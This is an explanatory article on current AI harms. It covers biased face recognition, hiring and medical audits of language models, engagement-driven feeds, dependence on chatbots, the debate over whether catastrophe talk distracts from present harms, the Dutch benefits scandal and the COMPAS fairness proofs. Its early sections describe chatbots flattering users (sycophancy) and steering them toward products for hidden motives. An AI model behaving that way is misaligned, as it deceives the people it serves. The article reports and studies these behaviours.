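# Present-day harms of AI systems: bias, manipulation, dependence and misinformation

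## What counts as a present-day harm of AI, and how is it measured?

Present-day harms of artificial intelligence are the injuries, losses and unfair treatment that AI systems already in use cause or help to cause. Examples include a hiring tool that scores women below equally qualified men, a feed that keeps a teenager scrolling past midnight, and a chatbot that praises a bad plan. Misinformation, which is false or misleading content whether or not anyone intends to deceive, also counts. Some researchers worry mainly about catastrophes that more capable AI might bring later, up to human extinction. People who speak of "present-day" or "immediate" harms usually mean to set those possibilities aside.

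### Three kinds of system

A classifier sorts people or things into categories, often by scoring, for example, how likely a borrower is to repay or how well an applicant fits a job. Developers train it on past cases with recorded outcomes, adjusting it until its predictions match the records as closely as possible. Many of those outcomes are human decisions, such as whom a firm hired or whom the police arrested. If the records come from a prejudiced recruiter, a very accurate classifier will repeat the prejudice. Researchers call this algorithmic bias, a systematic error or disadvantage that an automated system imposes on some groups more than on others.

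A recommender system chooses and orders what each user sees, as in a social media feed. It uses data on clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits, which the industry collectively calls engagement, and typically ranks highest whatever it predicts will produce more of it. In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) attribute this to platforms' reliance on advertising, which leads them to put engagement ahead of everything else. Because people can click only on what they see, the ranking also changes their behaviour, which then becomes the system's next data, in a cycle called a feedback loop.

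Modern chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which first learn to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of human writing. In preference training, people then compare answers, and developers adjust the model to give the kind that raters or users prefer. Many developers also train the model for correctness on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and computer code. Preference training can reward agreement, which leads to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or good advice warrant.

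Developers can rarely optimise directly for what people want from these systems, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, a video site that wants to show people useful videos might use minutes watched as its measure of usefulness. If one video takes ninety seconds to explain how to fix a dripping tap and another gives the same answer after eight minutes of chat, the site will rank the second higher, and people who make videos for a living will soon notice. Minutes watched does tell the site something about usefulness, because people abandon useless videos. But a longer watch time doesn't always mean a more useful video, and a system that optimises hard for minutes watched will find more and more cases where it doesn't.

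### Habit, dependence and manipulation

Heavy use is easy to count but hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a sample of accounts, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This pattern could arise because people found the product useful or because they found it hard to stop using.

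A habit is something a person does on cue with little thought, like opening an app in a lift, and can usually drop without much trouble. A person is dependent on a system when they find it hard to rely on it less, or when relying on it displaces other sources of help. Someone who has stopped confiding in friends because an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant) is easier to talk to would count as dependent, even at half an hour a day. Clinical addiction has to be diagnosed, and a high score on a questionnaire about chatbot use does not establish it. A useful comparison is the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder, which require impaired control, growing priority over the rest of life and continued play despite harm, with serious impairment, normally over at least a year.

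Persuasion and manipulation can be hard to tell apart. Persuasion offers reasons or evidence that the other person can examine. Manipulation bypasses that examination through deception, appeals to guilt or loneliness, or a hidden motive that would change how the listener took the message. Software can manipulate people without intending to. Schneier and Sanders give the example of a chatbot that mentions a product when the user cannot tell whether the product is a good answer to the question or the developer took a kickback from the manufacturer. The chatbot's wording may be the same in either case. An experiment that measures only how far people changed their minds therefore cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Researchers also have to examine whether the claims were true, what the system concealed, and whether people object once they learn how they were influenced.

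### What each kind of study can show

An audit tests the system itself. Researchers feed it inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same CV under a man's name and a woman's, and compare the outputs. Because only the name differs, a consistent gap must come from the name. Audits are cheap and can cover thousands of such pairs, but they don't show whether the employer followed the system's score or what happened to the applicant.

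In an observational study, researchers record what people do and how they fare without assigning anyone to use or avoid an AI system. This captures real use, sometimes by millions of people over years. But if heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or losing a job may have led to both. Researchers can adjust statistically for job loss if they asked about it.

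A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. The groups therefore start out alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. However, these trials are usually less realistic. Many last days or weeks, rely on volunteers, and test one version of a product that the company may have replaced before the results appear. Researchers who pay a few hundred people to leave a social network also learn little about what would happen if all those people's friends left too.

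Results come in units that are easy to misread. A rise from 10% to 12% is an increase of two percentage points, but a headline writer may call it a 20% increase. Loneliness and political hostility have no natural unit, so researchers compare effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely a quantity varies between people. Where scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle up to about the 54th percentile, a change they might never notice. An effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th.

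### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). An essay in the magazine Undark adds that a company gives up far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms its products do now. The newsletter Disconnect compared two events from one week in October 2025. A group of public figures signed a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and the press covered it heavily. The same week, a fabricated news report showed Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate for president of Ireland, pulling out of the race days before the vote. The newsletter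 argued that governments were focusing on superintelligence while harms like the fabricated report grew.

Price, a philosopher, replies with a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species, and observes that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far higher. Price also asks why anyone should have to choose between the two sets of risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also tries to connect them, arguing that harms from existing systems can worsen existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

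These arguments partly fail to address each other. Price gives a good reason to take catastrophe seriously, but that reason is not evidence that attention to it takes nothing away from other problems, and Price grants that time and money are finite. The critics' point about motive doesn't establish an effect on attention either. A firm may well hope that talk of extinction will draw attention away from its products, but whether it does is an empirical question.

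Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals from those harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or none. To keep the tone the same across groups, they used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how much it would matter.

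The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first study and showed no clear change in the third after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once (they had registered 69 in advance). Overall, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and they remained more worried about immediate harms even after seeing the doomsday headlines.

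In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third study, which was larger and which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly as a replication, the rating rose by 0.11, a change indistinguishable from zero. They call the evidence on impact mixed, which seems right, but it is weak support for the distraction hypothesis.

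The bigger limitation is that people answering a survey can rate every risk as worrying, while a regulator with a small staff has to choose which risks to work on. These participants also gave their ratings after only one brief set of headlines. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes cautiously said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, still lists the distraction question as contested. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics' strongest examples were about governments, which the experiments did not study.

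### How many people use these systems

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had about 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026. This figure is rough because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as OpenAI itself says, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Two months earlier, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* cited a report that ChatGPT had close to one billion weekly users, and also gave a figure of 950 million monthly users for Google's Gemini. These totals can't be meaningfully added together, since many people use both products and a monthly count runs higher than a weekly one.

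The numbers are larger for feeds. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users between July and September 2026, according to the Associated Press (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly to send messages, so it overstates the audience for the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. It also excludes TikTok and YouTube. No comparable count exists for classifiers, and many of the people they score never learn of it.

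### The amplification argument

Schneier and Sanders call the risks of AI "strikingly familiar" from a decade of social media. More broadly, prejudice, flattery and lying are all much older than computers. According to the amplification argument, AI mainly magnifies existing human failings rather than introducing wholly new ones. This argument combines four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

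1. **AI reproduces human failings.** An audit can test this, if the same failing also shows up in the data or the people the system learned from.
2. **AI enlarges them.** This takes a human baseline. Bias amplification, for instance, means that a system's output is more biased than the data or the people it learned from, and nobody can establish that by measuring the system alone.
3. **AI spreads them to more people.** Here the evidence is mostly about reach: who uses a system, how often, and what they would have used otherwise.
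4. **AI adds few new ones.** No experiment can confirm this outright. It weakens with each harm that turns up without a clear human precedent. Schneier and Sanders themselves stop short of it, since they expect AI to affect people in the ways social media does "and many more besides".

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A recruiter might wrongly reject 10 of every 100 qualified women and assess 200 of them a year, while a screening program wrongly rejects only 5 in 100 but assesses 100,000. The program is fairer than the recruiter, so the second claim is false, but it rejects 5,000 qualified women where the recruiter rejected 20. It would take 500 such recruiters to assess the same 100,000 women, and they would have wrongly rejected 10,000, so by this count the program does less harm than the people it replaces. The count leaves out whether the same women are rejected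 repeatedly. Recruiters have different blind spots, so a woman rejected by one may get past the next, but if every firm buys the same program, the same women may be rejected everywhere they apply.

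## Do AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others?

Many AI systems treat some groups worse than others, but the size of the gap varies greatly between products. In several recent hiring tests, white or male applicants fared worse. The evidence is strongest for face recognition, because a US government laboratory has tested these systems for years on photographs it does not release.

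### Face recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the problem famous by testing products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded by skin tone. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft then rebalanced its training data, and its product quickly became much more accurate for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The 2018 figures are therefore out of date. They also measure errors in classifying someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are.

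Face recognition software turns each photograph into a set of numbers, scores how similar two sets are, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold cuts false positives but adds false negatives. Operators normally set one threshold for everybody. If the software gives higher similarity scores to photographs of two different West African women than to photographs of two different eastern European men, it will produce more false positives for the women.

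In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the false positive rates of face recognition algorithms, which measure how often they wrongly match photos of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Gaps in false negatives were much smaller. Large gaps in false positives remained in March 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NIST figures from over a billion comparisons of good-quality portraits of different people. Across the ten best algorithms, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. With the best algorithm, West African women over 65 had about one false positive in 50 comparisons, while eastern European men aged 35 to 50 had about one in 15,000.

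I would not rely on that last contrast, because the data include few elderly West African women and a ratio of two noisy rates is noisier than either rate.

Mislabelled photographs are another problem, because a correct match can count as a false one if a visa photograph is filed under the wrong name. Such mistakes may be more common in some countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the federation that the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice, though that is a vendor's own estimate. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, also describes the gaps among top-ranked algorithms as very low. That is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 23. Among eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their algorithms to NIST, the federation found that Toshiba,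 Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps by birthplace, sex and age, while SenseTime's had widened.

Police usually search one photograph against a whole gallery, so a group with more faces in the gallery has more chances of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for European women, but the test gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 eastern European women. Gallery size can't explain a 19-fold gap between West African and European women in another example, because the gallery holds only 10,675 West African women. In a third example, no group's rate is more than three times that of eastern European women.

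British police were using facial recognition software that wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people. They run about 25,000 searches a month against a database of more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested searches for people who were not in the database. At a low threshold, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The Home Office said it had since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Documents obtained for Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the bias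 had been known for over a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that reduced it, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects.

*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches. It leaves out at least one more, the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed in November 2026, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest. The detective denies wrongdoing.

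Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. That fits the test results, but it could also reflect whose photographs police hold and whom they search for. Sixteen wrongful arrests is also a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police alone made with the technology's help in five years. Nobody knows how many other errors went unnoticed, and in some of the known cases police had not told the court that they relied on a match.

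A human check on a face recognition match is weaker protection than it sounds. The search returns the people in a photo database who look most like the suspect, so any innocent person it returns is likely to resemble the suspect. If police put that person's photograph in a line-up beside five random ones, the witness will tend to choose it. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Detroit now bars its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up.

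### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments also use software to score people for risk. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending, and a risk score in the Netherlands contributed to a scandal that led the cabinet to resign in 2021.

The Dutch state pays childcare benefits in advance and later calculates what each family was due. In 2013 the tax authority began scoring applications with a "risk classification model", a program that adjusted itself based on past cases. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher risk scores, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) documents. When a score was high, the authority suspended the family's payments and sent the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score.

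Human rules caused most of what happened next. The authority could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence too, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed the most, because the state had covered up to 96% of their childcare costs. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep collecting even when an accusation was wrong. Families lost their homes, and some broke up.

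The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that in 2014 parents of foreign descent were eight times as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for further checks, and seven times as likely to get the label for intent or gross negligence. These ratios do not isolate the effect of the citizenship question, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the two groups may have differed in income or childcare use. But citizenship was an input, and the institute considered the evidence strong enough to shift the burden of proof onto the tax authority.

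By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for redress, according to the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. It had paid out over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 for each parent it recognised as a victim, ministers told the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026).

### Changing only a name or a dialect

Chatbots have no input field for risk factors such as Dutch citizenship, so researchers audit language models with matched pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a name, a dialect or some other cue to a person's group. They average over many pairs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A difference in the model's responses to two names may not be due to race or sex alone, since a first name can also suggest age or class.

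In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in Standard American English and asked five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what the writer was like. No prompt mentioned race. The models linked the African American English versions to more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text written by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of Standard American English speakers. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers.

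No court decides cases this way, so the trials measure an association rather than a likely verdict. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the same models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. Training on human preferences had improved what the models said when the group was named, but had left their response to dialect largely unchanged.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted a psychological test for associations people may not admit to. A model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words such as "home", "salary", "wedding" and "office", and has to write one of the names beside each word. If it puts Julia beside the domestic words and Ben beside the office ones, it scores as biased, even if it rejects the stereotype when asked directly.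 They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found widespread bias in models that did well on standard explicit tests.

Matching names to words is very different from making a decision about a person, and a model that must choose a name for "wedding" can't give a neutral answer. Bai and colleagues therefore also had models choose between two people. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs. These were still forced choices, which tend to bring out small preferences.

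Later work on dialect suggests that the split between open and hidden bias is less clear than these two studies imply. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that bias increased when a model was given both dialect versions of a tweet together, and increased further when the prompt named the dialects. Extra training on matched examples reduced the gap for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but did not reduce it consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

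### Hiring

Résumé audits disagree about who is at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank documents by how closely they fit a job description. They changed the names on more than 500 real résumés. The models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

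In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they had five chatbots score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The chatbots tended to score women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than equally qualified white men. The researchers estimate that, for a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

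In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the résumés mattered more than the applicant's sex. When the models rated each résumé on its own, the gap between men and women nearly disappeared.

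Karvonen and Marks (2025) then made the task more like real recruitment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they report that simple instructions not to discriminate removed the gaps in a plain test. But gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared when they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. An employer who ran only the plain test would have missed these gaps. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

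A recruiter could overrule a biased score, although people working with a biased hiring tool often follow its preferences.

### Medical advice

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest medical audits, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They took 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real, and wrote each in 32 versions with the same medical details. One version had no social description, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

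The models' advice changed depending on how the patient was described. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, while they often recommended basic tests or none for those described as having low or middle incomes.

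More treatment isn't always better, so it is not obvious who loses from each of these gaps. An unnecessary scan costs money and may expose the patient to radiation, but missing a necessary one can be worse. The psychiatric referrals are easier to judge, because nothing in the patient's condition called for them. The group labels were explicit in the prompts, so these models had not learned to disregard them. An older and better-known US medical algorithm underestimated the needs of sick Black patients without using race as an input, because it used health costs as a proxy for need.

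Ordinary conversation seems to produce much smaller differences, perhaps because everyday questions, such as how to boil an egg, give a model little opportunity to discriminate. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI varied the user's name and found no overall difference in the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Where the name changed an answer, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI was testing its own product and used another language model to do the grading, but it had access to real patterns of use that outside researchers lack.

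### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan's rankers measure how similar two texts are, while chatbots have usually had preference training, including on questions about race and sex. Developers do this training differently, and it may lead some models to go beyond equal treatment and favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. The hiring results fit that explanation, but none of these audits tests it directly.

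The form of the question also matters. A model that scores applicants separately can give two equally good candidates the same score. If it has to pick one, even a slight preference for a name, or for the first résumé on the page, can determine its choice.

Selective hiring also magnifies small gaps. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average 0.1 SD higher. If 50% of the lower-scoring group clears the cut-off, about 54% of the other group does, which is 8% more. If only 10% of the lower-scoring group clears it, about 11.9% of the other group does, which is 19% more. The relative gap in outcomes is larger in the second case even though the model's scores are no more biased.

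An audit result therefore applies to the particular model, prompt and decision rule tested. An employer can't safely infer from a study of GPT-4o whether its own screening tool favours women or men.

### Is hidden bias getting worse?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that most of these biases have persisted in later models and often worsened. Their paper is a commentary with no new tests, and it bases this claim on five studies, including those by Hofmann and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues.

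Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models showed more bias against African American English but less open prejudice. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that implicit bias rose with model size and the amount of training data, while explicit bias fell. But newer models differ from older ones in more than size, because developers also change the data and the preference training between releases. The newest model that Hofmann and colleagues tested was GPT-4, released in 2023, and the models that Bai and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier.

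In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing how bias changes across model generations. They had models assign jobs to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability, and newer and larger models sorted the groups more unequally. The result is worrying, but it concerns how a model generalises from a few early successes and failures, so it can't show whether prejudice against existing groups has grown. The fifth study is about judging character from faces.

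Some evidence suggests that bias is not getting worse in newer models. In OpenAI's test of user names, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced the most harmful stereotypes. When the newer chatbots that Karvonen and Marks tested showed a racial gap, they favoured Black applicants, which is still bias but not a worsening of the older bias against them. Kondapally and colleagues' results support the claim that dialect bias persists, but don't show that it has increased from one release to the next.

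There is therefore good evidence that bias has persisted, at least for dialect and word associations, but not that it has generally worsened. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the current major models, and each new one as it comes out, on the same matched pairs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call for a public register that would do roughly this, and for developers to keep old models available so that outsiders can compare them with newer ones.

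## Where does the bias come from, and can it be removed?

Most algorithmic bias comes from a system's training examples or from the quantity its developers told it to predict. Developers can often reduce the bias once they know which one caused it. But when two groups differ in how often the predicted outcome is recorded, an imperfect score can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

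### Samples, labels and text

Training usually minimises a system's average error, and a small group counts for little in an average. Suppose 95% of the photographs used to train a face classifier show light-skinned people. Cutting the error rate on those photographs by one percentage point improves the average as much as cutting it by 19 points on the other 5%. The classifier therefore comes to rely on features that work for the majority. The obvious remedy is to collect more photographs of underrepresented people, which worked for Microsoft after *Gender Shades*.

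More data doesn't help if the labels, the recorded answers that a system learns to reproduce, are prejudiced. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on a decade of its own hiring data, in which it had tended to hire men. The tool learned to mark down CVs that mentioned an all-women college, and Amazon retired it, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. If recruiters rejected women more often than equally good men, a tool can learn to do the same without being told anyone's sex, because anything that distinguishes a woman's CV helps to predict rejection. Training it on ten times as many CVs judged by the same recruiters would only teach it their preferences more precisely. If the labels are noisy as well as prejudiced, the tool can become more biased than the recruiters were.

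Language models learn associations from unlabelled text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, a model predicts better by giving "she" a higher probability. This association is partly accurate, since most nurses are women, but it does harm when a model uses it to judge a man applying for a nursing job. Filtering out hateful text won't remove the association, because it is spread across millions of harmless sentences.

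### When cost stands in for illness

A system can also be biased because its developers chose a bad proxy. The best-documented case is the medical algorithm that underestimated the needs of sick Black patients, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much help they needed.

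The algorithm predicted costs fairly well for both Black and white patients. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a check of its accuracy at its official task would have found little wrong. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on white patients with the same number of conditions. The algorithm correctly predicted the lower spending, and the programme then treated it as lower need.

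To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original algorithm. Under the new one, the difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

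The best-known estimate in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from simulating a programme in which Black and white patients at the cut-off are equally sick, not from changing the target.

Cost was an understandable choice of proxy, because sick people cost more and insurers already record every bill. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People with poor access to care probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the 84% may overstate how much of the bias the new score removed.

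### The COMPAS dispute

Changing the target helped because everyone could agree that the programme was meant for sick people. The argument over COMPAS, the program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, was about what would make a score fair.

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence, the program had rated about 45% of the Black defendants and about 23% of the white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk much more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

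Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. That was also true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. The proof uses four quantities, each measured separately within a group:

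- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do *not* reoffend but were rated high risk.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but were rated low risk.

Northpointe's standard was equal PPV, and ProPublica's was equal FPR and FNR.

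Take a group of N people. Np of them reoffend, and the program correctly rates a share 1 − FNR of those as high risk. This gives Np(1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

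If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). The group with the higher base rate must therefore have the higher false positive rate. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffend and were rated high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend but were rated high risk | 150 | 60 |
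| Do not reoffend, in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In both groups, 70% of the people rated high-risk reoffend. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B.

In the Broward County data, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping PPV equal would have made the program miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended (the false negative rate).

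Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They start from calibration, which requires, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group reoffend. Adding up the scores in a calibrated group gives the number of people who reoffend, so the average score equals p, the share of the group who reoffend. If the average score in both groups is x for people who do not reoffend and y for people who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p in each group, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). When p differs between the groups, this equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

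### How much does the proof settle?

The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or if the base rates are equal. No one can predict crime perfectly, so critics have focused on the base rates. These come from police and court records of arrests and convictions, but discussions of the proof usually treat them as rates of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, some of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The formula still holds for the recorded data, but neither side's figures then show how the program treats people who actually reoffend.

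Another reply is that the proof rules out only exact equality. According to the formula, if Black defendants in Broward County had the same error rates as white defendants, a high-risk rating would be right about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Some people would accept that gap in exchange for equal error rates. Chouldechova suggests that this may be the best option in some cases, and a court could equalize the error rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. However, the court could then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which is hard to defend under US law and which many people consider the definition of discrimination.

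Defenders of a single cut-off also argue that unequal false positive rates are not evidence of unfair treatment, since they appear even when every individual's risk is estimated correctly. This is a good objection to using error rates alone to test for bias, but it doesn't show that COMPAS estimated everyone's risk correctly. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

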